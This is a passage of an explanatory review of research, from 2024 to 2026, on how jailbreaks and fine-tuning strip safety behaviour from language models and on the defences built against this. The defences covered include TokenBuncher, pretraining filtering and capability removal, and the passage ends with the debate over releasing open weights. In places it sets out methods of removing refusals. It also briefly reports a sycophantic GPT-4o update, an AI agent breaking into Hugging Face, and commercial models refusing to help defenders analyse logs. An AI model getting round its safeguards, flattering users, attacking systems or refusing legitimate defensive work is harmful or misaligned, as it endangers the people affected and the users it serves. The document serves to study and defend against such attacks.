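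That figure could be too high or too low. Individual jailbreaks, each tested on 30 tasks, reduced the agents' ability by 1.7% to 75.6%. The agents followed many of the jailbreaks' instructions only part of the time, so full compliance might have reduced their ability further. But Zhu and colleagues adapted jailbreaks designed for single questions, and they expect that a more sophisticated attacker might preserve more of the agents' ability.

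### Why the two studies disagree about capable models

Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax was about the same for larger models as for smaller ones, while Zhu and colleagues found that it fell steadily as models improved. This may be partly because the two sets of models hardly overlap in ability. The largest Llama model scored 82.8% on biology questions from WMDP, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the Claude models, scored 82.2%. The tax may be high for every model up to about that level and fall above it. The Claude results fit this explanation, since the average tax fell most between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4. However, WMDP is a rough measure of general ability, and the two teams asked the questions in different ways.

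The jailbreaks also differed. Nineteen of the 28 that the Anthropic team used disguise the question, so the model has to decipher it before answering. More capable models do this better. In a check of three of the models' answers to GPQA Diamond, success at recovering the question correlated strongly with accuracy (0.79), and Opus 4.5 could read several disguises that Haiku 4.5 could not.

The 28 jailbreaks did not include those with the heaviest losses in the 2025 study. Those attacks may distort the question before it reaches the model, in which case a more capable model would give a good answer to the wrong question and its extra ability wouldn't show. This is only a possible explanation, because Nikolić and colleagues took steps to keep the questions intact. Disguise can't explain the whole trend among the Claude models either, because several jailbreaks that didn't rely on it also caused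 much smaller losses after Haiku 4.5, mostly in single digits.

Thinking time probably matters as well, because a model that can reason at length has more chance to sort out a confusing input before it answers. Opus 4.6 lost 17.5% of its accuracy on GPQA Diamond in its ordinary mode and 5.5% at maximum thinking. The Llama 3.1 models have no thinking mode.

Differences in scoring make it hard to compare the size of the losses. All the questions in the Claude study were multiple-choice. A model that normally scored 82% on WMDP and then forgot everything would still get 25% by guessing, so its tax would be about 70%. On GSM8K, which has no options to guess from, the tax could reach 100%. Zhu and colleagues also counted refusals as errors, whereas the 2025 study excluded them. This would make Zhu and colleagues' losses look larger, while keeping the best of ten ways of asking probably made them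 look smaller. Neither choice obviously explains why the losses shrank from model to model.

Testing the 2025 jailbreaks on the newer Claude models would settle much of the disagreement. For now, the later study gives better evidence about the strongest models, although it covers only one company's. Its averages may even overstate how much ability a model loses in a successful attack, because the researchers measured lost ability separately from success, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current filters. An attacker would choose one that does, and the strongest attack was also among those that reduced ability the least. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on lost ability when they argue that a model is safe to release.

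### How much of the contrast with fine-tuning remains

Fine-tuning can also make a model much less capable. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tampered with 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters in as many as nine ways, mostly by fine-tuning. They measured harm with StrongREJECT and ability with MMLU-Pro. When they searched only for the most harmful result, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%, a loss of about 70% by the jailbreak tax formula.

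An attacker can avoid that loss. When the comparison was repeated using only altered models that had lost no more than 10% of their original MMLU-Pro score, all 21 models could still reach a StrongREJECT score above 0.74. In a smaller test of fine-tuning, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93, so larger models were no safer.

A model can stay within a 10% limit on one benchmark and still lose other abilities. Hossain and colleagues found that when MMLU-Pro fell by 10% or more, scores for instruction following, conversation, maths and coding usually fell too. But in Microsoft's study, instruction following fell while MMLU rose.

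The training method matters about as much as the choice of jailbreak, as the gap between score-based and supervised training in Feng and colleagues' experiments showed. The ranges of performance loss from jailbreaks and fine-tuning therefore overlap almost completely. Either can severely damage a model when done badly, and the best versions of both barely lower its scores on short tests.

The contrast still holds fairly well for small open-weight models, which people can fine-tune most easily. Haiku 4.5 is the closest to them in the Claude study, though it isn't open-weight, and it lost a third of its accuracy under the average jailbreak. For the strongest closed models, the contrast has mostly disappeared on single questions. An attacker usually can't retrain those models freely, but a good jailbreak no longer makes them much less useful.

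Jailbreaks and fine-tuning also differ in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. A jailbreak has to get past the provider's filters on every request, and may stop working when the provider updates them. Someone running a fine-tuned copy on their own hardware faces no such filters. But they can only use models whose weights they can get, while a jailbreak needs only an ordinary customer's access.

Fine-tuning is most likely to keep an advantage in ability over jailbreaks on long tasks, because a jailbroken agent may carry the jailbreak's extra burden from step to step. The agent test gives a rough idea of the size of this advantage. The version of Opus 4.6 without refusals scored 58.6% without a jailbreak and about 35% under the average jailbreak. However, Anthropic trained that version itself, so the higher score doesn't reflect any ability an outsider would lose by removing the refusals from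 a finished model. None of the fine-tuning studies measured that loss on tasks of similar length.

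## Attempts to make safety behaviour survive fine-tuning, 2024 to 2026

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can try to make its safeguards resistant to tampering. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights. Proud and Fram (2026) point out in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* that anyone with enough computing power can train a new model from scratch, so a defence can only make an attack harder, not impossible.

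Defenders usually try to slow the removal of safety behaviour, or to make removal destroy the model's other abilities so that the result is of little use. The released model still has to do ordinary work well and answer harmless questions. It should also be able to learn new harmless tasks, since customising a model is one of the main reasons people download it.

### Defences built for supervised fine-tuning

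Most defences proposed by 2025 assumed that an attacker would use supervised fine-tuning on harmful example answers. RepNoise pushes the model's internal activity on harmful material towards random noise, so that further training has less to build on. Booster simulates a small step of harmful training and penalises the model for learning from it. CTRAP and SEAM aim to make the model collapse if someone trains it on harmful answers.

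Feng and colleagues found that all four defences did poorly against score-based training. In their tests, the protection was gone within 50 weight updates. In supervised fine-tuning, the example answers set the direction of change in advance, so a defender can simulate the attack. A model trained on scores writes its own answers, and the direction depends on which of them score well.

### How TokenBuncher works

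Feng and colleagues designed their own defence, TokenBuncher, to reduce the variation in a model's answers to harmful requests before release. It relies on a limitation of score-based training, which gets no learning signal from a group of answers with equal scores. If the model refuses a harmful request in almost the same words every time, there is no better answer to reward.

It measures variation by entropy:

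H = − Σ p(token) × log p(token)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. If four tokens each have a probability of 0.25, the entropy is 1.39. If one has 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, it is 0.17, and if one token is certain, it is zero. TokenBuncher averages the entropy over all the tokens in an answer. Feng and colleagues also prove that the gradient, which determines how far an update moves the weights, can't exceed a constant times the square root of the average entropy. Cutting the average entropy to a hundredth therefore lowers this limit to a tenth.

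They first tried minimising entropy directly on a collection of harmful requests, which helped only partly. After score-based training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave unsafe answers to 42.5% of StrongREJECT requests instead of 78.6%, but on HarmBench the share fell only from 45.0% to 40.5%. The low entropy had not fully carried over to new requests, so some answers still varied enough to earn different scores.

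The final version uses reinforcement learning for the defence itself. The developer runs GRPO with these rewards:

reward on harmful requests = − average entropy

reward on harmless requests = − KL divergence from the original model

The model writes its own answers during this training, so the defence also covers unusual answers that a fixed dataset might miss. The reward for harmful requests strengthens refusal indirectly, by making the model more certain of what it already tends to say, which for most such requests is a refusal. The reward for harmless requests keeps the model's other answers as varied as before. On a test of creative thinking, the defended models all scored around 4, and each score changed by less than 0.1.

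With low entropy, the tokens of a refusal have nearly all the probability, but the remaining tokens keep their old order. If an attacker weakens the refusal, the next most probable tokens are still those of a coherent harmful answer. TokenBuncher's other component, the Token Noiser, scrambles that order by training the model to give the refusal token 99% of the probability and spread the last 1% at random over the rest of the vocabulary. The model rarely draws from that 1% in normal use, but training that shifts probability away from the refusal amplifies the noise and turns the answers into gibberish.

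The two components conflict somewhat, because spreading probability at random raises entropy slightly. The developer therefore trains only for low entropy during the first eighth of training, then alternates between the two components.

### What TokenBuncher achieved in its developers' tests

Feng and colleagues tested the defence on three models with four RL algorithms, including GRPO and PPO. They measured the harmful score, which is the share of answers that a classifier marks as unsafe, and report an average reduction of 52.4%. Their individual results show a larger drop, from an average of about 63% without a defence to 0.6% with it. They report an average performance loss of 0.3% on ordinary tasks, although single benchmark scores rose or fell by up to 2.6 points.

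The table compares the defences on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The middle columns show results after a GRPO attack, and the last two show the drawbacks of each defence before any attack. The specialist questions are the reworded questions about dangerous subjects that Feng and colleagues used to check whether harmful answers were correct.

| Defence | Unsafe answers, StrongREJECT | Specialist questions right | GSM8K before attack | Harmless questions answered before attack |
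|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 65.4% | 89.4% | 98.4% |
| RepNoise | 75.4% | 62.3% | 77.0% | 44.4% |
| CTRAP | 68.7% | 53.4% | 60.2% | 80.0% |
| Booster | 57.2% | 38.5% | 69.0% | 75.6% |
| SEAM | 71.9% | 53.3% | 36.4% | 59.6% |
| TokenBuncher | 0.3% | 8.0% | 87.6% | 96.0% |

The harmless questions in the last column sound harmful, so they show whether a defence makes the model refuse too much. The older defences had substantial drawbacks for users and little benefit. With TokenBuncher, the attacked model answered fewer specialist questions correctly than the original model, even though the original refuses most of them.

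The defended model could still learn harmless tasks. During ordinary fine-tuning, its accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle and on GSM8K rose about as fast as the original model's, and the protection remained afterwards. Unsafe answers also stayed below 2% when the attack was extended to several times its usual length.

TokenBuncher was weaker against requests very unlike those it had trained on. When the attack used such requests, unsafe answers rose to about 14% on both test sets. Adding some of them to the defender's data brought the figure back to 0.5% or less, so a developer has to anticipate a wide range of requests. Supervised fine-tuning is a more serious gap, because TokenBuncher was not built to stop it. When the researchers used supervised fine-tuning before score-based training, the model could regain harmful behaviour, but it lost ability, and it lost more when they added SEAM.

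Feng and colleagues ran all of these tests themselves, and they warn that attackers may find more effective strategies. Other defences that looked strong in their developers' tests have looked much weaker when other people tested them.

### Defences for fine-tuning services

Providers that sell fine-tuning can also build a defence into the training. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes one for services where the customer supplies the scorer and the provider updates the model. The provider mixes a few openly harmful answers, written by another model, with answers from the model being trained, and sends them all to the scorer. If the scorer rates the harmful ones higher, the provider reverses the reward, so training pushes the model away from harmful answers.

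In the experiments, this check reliably identified harmful scorers and limited the loss of safety behaviour, while the model still learned from harmless scorers. When a customer knew about the check and tried to hide the scorer's preference, more harmful scorers escaped detection. However, hiding the preference also disrupted the training signal that the customer wanted, and the defence still worked.

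### TamperBench

Developers of defences have used different attacks, models and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them.

TamperBench is meant to close this gap by testing every defence in the same way. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model. They judged each defence by the configuration that gave the highest StrongREJECT score while keeping the loss of MMLU-Pro accuracy within 10%.

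They first examined five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct published by other teams. One of them, TAR, which is trained against simulated tampering, lowered the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12. However, its MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 18% before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from ignoring the requested answer format and the rest from wrong answers. Another version, CRL, kept its ability and lost less safety behaviour in harmless fine-tuning, with an average harmfulness score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Under deliberate attacks, both models averaged 0.85.

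The team then applied seven defences to three models with 8 billion parameters. Four of them, including Booster, changed the average result of deliberate attacks by no more than 0.04 on two of the models. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to between 7% and 9%, no better than guessing among ten options, but attacks still brought the average harmfulness score to at least 0.70. A model that could only guess at exam questions would be unlikely to give answers specific and convincing enough to score that high, so these two defences may have damaged the models' ability to take the test more than their underlying knowledge.

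Some of the defences did better against a weaker attack, which was short and used little harmful data. After the researchers tuned Booster for that attack, it reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Full-strength attacks still scored at least 0.82 against every version they tuned. Such a defence might be useful on a service that limits what customers can train, or against accidental damage, but it gives little protection to a downloaded model.

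TamperBench did not include score-based training or TokenBuncher. Its results are a reason to distrust developers' own tests, but they don't show whether TokenBuncher would hold up.

### Why defences erode under continued training

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues offer an explanation for these failures in *A Few Steps Further* (first released in May 2026 and since revised). They surveyed fifteen defences and sorted them by what each is meant to prevent. "Anchoring" defences are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. "Self-destruction" defences let it learn that behaviour but are meant to make its other abilities collapse. TokenBuncher, which they did not survey, combines the two ideas.

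All fifteen defences rely on limited assumptions about the attack. Some keep the model safe under small changes to its weights or internal activity. Some scramble the information about harmful subjects that the model holds when the defence is applied. Others train the model against a short simulated attack, or train it so that getting better at harmful answers makes it worse at ordinary ones. The defender has to choose a method before release, so the attacker can choose an attack afterwards and keep training. Once training changes the model beyond what the defender prepared for, nothing maintains the protection.

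Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four models and attacked each with supervised fine-tuning at three strengths, in 72 runs. They measured harmfulness and ability at 21 points in each run. Every defended model was more harmful at the end than at release, with an average rise of 0.37 on the StrongREJECT scale. In the strongest attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 at the end, and the undefended model scored 0.528.

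Some of these rises were very small, the smallest being 0.02. One defence, VAA, kept the harmfulness of the Zephyr model below 0.07 throughout, but it had already reduced the model's average score on four ability tests from 66% to 43% before the attack began. On Qwen3-8B, VAA worked partly because the model lost much of its ability. Harmfulness peaked at 0.36 and ended at 0.24, while ability fell from 46% to 26%, roughly the level of guessing.

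Attacks didn't always reduce a model's ability. A defence called Vaccine left Llama 2 with a harmfulness score of 0.01 and an ability score of 45%. The strongest attack raised harmfulness to 0.39 and ability to 54%, so it may have undone some of the defence's side effects along with its protection.

Each run used a single random seed and the same set of harmful examples, and a defence that survived the longest attack might still fail under a longer one. TokenBuncher's results under longer score-based training are encouraging in this respect, but the attack in this study was supervised, which TokenBuncher was not designed to resist.

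### Filtering dangerous material from pretraining data

These defences all start from a finished model that has already learned about dangerous subjects. An alternative is to keep material on those subjects out of the pretraining data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) argues that because models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, changing the data at that stage could shape what they know. If a model has never learned about a dangerous subject, removing its refusals exposes little knowledge of it.

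O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, made the most detailed case for filtering dangerous material out of pretraining data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Before training, a program flagged every document containing at least two terms associated with dangerous biology, about 8% of the pretraining collection. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document. In a milder version, they used a small classifier in the last stage of training to identify harmless flagged documents and put them back. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

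The researchers measured the effect of filtering with biology questions from WMDP. Choosing the longest answer gets 46% of these right, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated ability.

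O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. They fine-tuned the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. Harmless fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading post-training safeguard, but didn't change the filtered models' scores at all.

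The attack they survived took about 17 hours on two processors, which is long by the standards of the field but not expensive. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) assumes a price of $5 per processor-hour, which puts the cost at about $170, but it still calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Combining filtering with circuit breaking reduced this problem, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The researchers also tried adding deliberately false documents about the subject to make it harder to learn. This gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models still learned biology vocabulary from the false documents.

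Filtering also protects only against harm that depends on specialist knowledge. It would do little to stop a model from writing a message that tricks a pensioner into revealing a bank password, because that takes the same skills as writing any persuasive letter. For such requests, developers still depend on the model's refusals.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filter the training data and also use some of the removed documents as negative examples. They trained models with up to about 1 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Every 50 steps, training included one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on before it could predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

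The largest model needed 2.09 million tokens to recover, about 20 times the 0.10 million it needed after filtering alone. The smallest needed only three times as many as after filtering alone, so the method seems to work better as models grow. It had only a slight effect on general text, though the models also got somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. Even for the largest model, recovery took only about one ten-thousandth as much text as the original training.

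### Is the resistance due to missing knowledge?

An October 2026 paper questions whether lack of knowledge is the reason filtered models resist fine-tuning. Different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs, just as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both make 12. The choice among these sets, called the model's parameterization, affects how fast the model learns even though it doesn't change the model's answers.

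In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) tested this on the models from *Deep Ignorance*. They fine-tuned filtered and unfiltered models for 293 updates on the WMDP biology questions, in their original form and in equivalent forms.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
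| Unfiltered, original form | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original form | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, equivalent form | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, equivalent form | 61.5% | 42.7% |

In their original forms, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered model, but an equivalent form of the filtered model matched the unfiltered model on the training questions. Converting the unfiltered model to an equivalent form made it appear more resistant, although it had lost no knowledge. It then took 225 updates to reach 60% on the training questions, compared with 150 for the filtered model in its original form.

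Rosati and colleagues conclude that the earlier results were artefacts of parameterization, which is a stronger claim than the table supports. On new questions, the filtered model's faster form still scored six points below the unfiltered model, although the difference is uncertain with three runs of each. The comparison also uses the unfiltered model's original form, but an attacker could look for the fastest form of either model. The experiment ran for 293 updates, compared with 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance*, so it doesn't show what would happen over a longer run.

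Their mathematical argument is more secure. Suppose a model has a single weight, a, and outputs a times its input, when the correct output is the input itself. If a is 0, the output is always 0 and gives no information about the rule. The loss is ½(a − 1)², whose slope at 0 is −1, so one update with a step size of 1 moves a to the correct value. A model can therefore hold no information about a task and still learn it in one step, so showing that the information is gone doesn't guarantee that recovery will be slow.

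Rosati and colleagues say this limits what a developer can guarantee, but that filtering may still be useful. The same caution applies to DETER, because its twentyfold gain also comes from comparing learning speeds. Glarou and Jaggi used the fastest learning rate they found for each model, which makes their comparison fairer but doesn't necessarily account for parameterization.

### Deleting a capability from a finished model

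Filtering requires a developer to decide what to exclude before an expensive training run. Deleting a dangerous capability when testing reveals it would be more convenient. In November 2026, Proud and Fram, at the AI company Reflection, tested whether existing methods can do this. A method had to remove the chosen capability, keep it removed after fine-tuning and direct edits to the weights, and leave neighbouring skills intact. No method met all three requirements.

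The experiments used harmless stand-ins, such as facts about geography and films and the ability to program in Perl, in models with 67 million to 8 billion parameters. Some of the removals turned out to be superficial. Two edited versions of Qwen3-8B refused all 159 geography questions, including one about the capital of Canada. When a smaller model supplied a list of possible answers that included the right one, the edited models picked it 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the original. Across all 159 questions, the smaller model's most frequent answer was right about as often as the edited models' choices, so the list accounted for much of their accuracy.

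When Proud and Fram tried to remove the model's Perl ability by editing every layer, the ability declined slowly and then collapsed, with the share of problems solved falling from 46% to 11% in six training steps. This made it very hard to stop at the right point, and other runs damaged Bash, a related programming language, before they had removed enough Perl. Editing a single layer made it possible to stop at the right point in all five runs, but each of those models regained at least half of its lost ability after fine-tuning on eight examples.

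Measurements can overstate how much of a capability has been removed. Developers often train with more precise numbers than they use in the released weights, and rounding can erase very small changes. In early Perl experiments, the measured removal was 2.3 to 7.2 times as large in the training copy as in the saved one. A developer who checked only the training copy could therefore release a model with much of the capability still in place. Rounding also erased some attempts to recover the capability with small updates, but larger updates survived it, so it doesn't protect the model.

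Proud and Fram then tried four methods of finding the weights or internal features behind a fact and editing only those. None clearly improved on untargeted edits. They attribute this partly to pretraining, which scatters related concepts across shared weights. One of their next plans is to direct what a model learns about a chosen subject into a separate part of its weights during training, so that a developer can remove that part before release.

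## What developers, hosts and researchers do about it, 2025 to 2026

No defence has reliably preserved a model's refusals in independent tests. A developer that wants to release a model's weights can instead assume that somebody will remove the refusals, and measure beforehand what the model could do without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025.

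### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Developers of other open-weight models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often their models refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that such figures describe only the version the developer releases. The OpenAI team took a nearly finished copy of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and tried to make it as dangerous as a capable attacker could. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of over a million dollars who couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

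They first removed the model's refusals using reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. The model then refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA. The largest models in Microsoft's study had 20 billion parameters, so this is evidence that score-based training also works on a model about six times that size. However, GPQA is a multiple-choice test, and Microsoft's models declined most at following instructions.

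Wallace and colleagues then trained the model further in biology and cybersecurity, two of the three areas in which OpenAI tracks severe risks. They left out the third, a model's ability to improve AI systems, because they thought gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level and that a little more training would not change that. For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser. For cybersecurity, they used capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles about breaking into practice systems.

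One of the biology tests shows why refusal rates are a poor guide. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the human experts. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

To decide what these scores meant for the release, the researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with other models, including a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 without refusals. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On further tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the two scored about the same on average. In cybersecurity, the retrained gpt-oss did worse than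 o3.

The other comparison was with three existing open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss generally did best of the four at biology, though often by a small margin. On the SecureBio tests, it scored 3 to 5 points above the DeepSeek model. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available, and these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

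The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the team gave only their own model the extra training. But judging each release by how much it adds can miss a larger increase in risk. If every developer goes slightly beyond the best model already available, the small increases can add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous. The tests also measure only what an attacker could do with the methods of August 2025, and people can keep retraining the same weights with better methods as long as copies exist.

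OpenAI had also reduced the biology text in the model's training data, cutting several datasets by about half, but this had no clear effect. OpenAI's closed model o4-mini, trained without this reduction, did about as well on biology with its refusals removed. Filtering may have worked better in *Deep Ignorance* because the filtered models had seen far less of the relevant material.

### How common such tests are

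According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review written in 2025, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it in this way before release. The review is weak evidence about models released since then, but in July 2026 the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) still described such tests as uncommon.

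They add that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously. A test covers only the changes the testers try, and Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning. The review lists many other ways to alter a model, including merging it with another model or deleting some of its weights. Researchers have rarely studied these as attacks on models built to resist tampering.

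Outsiders can run similar tests after a release, as they did with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an assessment of the model's hacking ability on September 17. Anthropic followed on September 29 with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Such tests can warn the people who defend computer systems, but they come too late to affect the release.

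### What a fine-tuning service can check

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service has more options, starting with checking the customer's data. In supervised fine-tuning, it can read the example answers or screen them with a filter. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2025 that checking training examples one by one is not enough, because examples that each look harmless can still teach a model to give harmful answers.

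In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, so the customer's files may contain no answers to inspect. The provider also has to examine the scoring criteria and what they reward in practice. Huang and colleagues propose doing this by giving the customer's scorer answers that the provider already knows are harmful.

Whichever method the customer chooses, the provider can test the resulting model before letting anyone use it. In its blog post about the fifteen-model study, Microsoft advises teams to run safety tests alongside capability tests whenever they adapt a model. One of the Llama models that Guo and colleagues trained on ordinary examples would probably have passed a capability test, although it had begun to answer nearly half of the harmful requests. Testing once per dataset isn't enough, because Cao and colleagues found that training runs on the same data can differ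 widely.

A customer's model can fail a safety test even if the customer meant no harm. The customer may have caused the damage by accident, or may have a good reason to want fewer refusals, such as training content moderators. The provider can ask who the customer is and what the model is for, then repair the model, restrict it or refuse to run it.

A provider can also act after the model is in use. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from the hosting platform Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when the review was written.

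Developers could combine the two approaches by offering hosted fine-tuning first and releasing the weights later. The review suggests leaving training data unrestricted during the hosted period, so that customers have little reason to disguise harmful data and the developer sees more realistic misuse. The developer would then knowingly run harmful training on its own machines, and an attacker who expected the weights to become public could wait for the release.

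Another intermediate step is to release part of the model and keep the rest on the developer's servers. This makes the model slower because the two parts have to exchange data for every token. Researchers also don't yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part.

### Hosting platforms and altered models

Most people who use a model without refusals can download one that somebody else has altered instead of retraining it themselves. In May 2026, Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had over 6,000 models altered by one popular weight-editing method, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) reports that in July the site had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed.

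The two counts cover different sets of labels, so they can't be used to measure how fast the total grew between May and July. They also depend on how uploaders labelled their models. They miss altered models without a tag, and they may include tagged models that still refuse some requests or have lost much of their ability. The counts also don't measure how many people used judge-model feedback. The May count covers only weight editing, which suggests that the method in Microsoft's study isn't the main source of these models.

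The tagged models make up about 0.2% of the more than 3 million models on Hugging Face, but a single capable model can serve any number of users.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary by a service that tracks platform rules, anyone uploading material that could be used to produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror content must first take steps to reduce that risk. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, and users can challenge its decisions.

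A model without refusals doesn't necessarily break these rules, because its maker may not have designed it for a prohibited purpose. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had explicitly marketed for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found that other altered models were still available in November, including another version of GLM-5.3 from the same creator and some models that were also advertised for attacks. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one and left the rest.

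The code-hosting site GitHub prohibits AI projects that are designed for or encourage certain kinds of abuse, such as making sexual images of people without their consent. It also considers how a project is configured and marketed. Rules based on purpose are easier to enforce against people who advertise a harmful one than against people who upload the same weights with a neutral description.

Checking the models directly would be better, but the review notes that Hugging Face and similar platforms struggle to identify models that violate their policies because there are so many, their designs differ, and new ones keep arriving. Researchers have developed methods that can infer from the weights alone which model another was derived from. A host could use these to find unlabelled copies of a particular model, but it would still have to test whether each copy had lost its refusals.

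People who study the problem disagree about how much a host should remove. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but that offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed adds an obvious risk. The developer of one removal tool replied that removing refusals merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make weight editing possible, said he felt "a bit torn".

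### The dispute over releasing weights

Removing altered models from one platform would make them harder to find, but anyone with the original weights could make more. The larger dispute is therefore about whether developers should release the weights of very capable models at all.

Anthropic bases its case for caution on the controls available to a closed provider. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the company screens requests for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts. Neither control applies to someone who downloads a model. Harm is already evident in image generation, where the summary reports that altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

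The concern with GLM-5.3 is hacking. About five months before its September post, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with similar abilities. It gave access only to selected defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). Fasano and colleagues also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place.

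These findings support two separate complaints, one about the model's refusals and the other about its abilities. Z.ai could have trained the model to refuse more firmly, which would have made the released version harder to misuse. But firmer refusals would probably not have stopped someone from retraining the model, given how easily others have removed the refusals of gpt-oss and many smaller models. If the abilities are too dangerous to spread, only withholding the weights or keeping the model from acquiring those abilities would address that.

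Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, replied in October that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to it. Blanco reports that Lambert sees this as weakening the case for banning open models. The lack of a publicly linked attack is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is short, and the victim of an attack may never learn which model the attacker used.

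Supporters of open weights also point out that businesses and researchers can run an open model on their own machines, adapt it and usually pay less than for a closed one. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. Bengio and colleagues add that open models reduce single points of failure and are easier to study for safety. Most of the experiments on removing and protecting safety behaviour needed direct access to a model's weights, so outside researchers could hardly have done them on closed models.

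Refusals can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face and, according to Fortune (2026), carried out tens of thousands of automated actions. The company asked leading commercial models to help analyse its logs, but their safeguards blocked the requests. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that the company used an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai instead. A closed provider could solve this by giving trusted defenders a less restricted model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but a company under attack may not have time to apply for access.

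Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with free ones. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), argues that open weights spread AI leadership across companies, institutions and communities, and promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder. If the purchase goes through, one of the most prominent advocates of open weights will also be responsible for deciding which altered models the platform removes.

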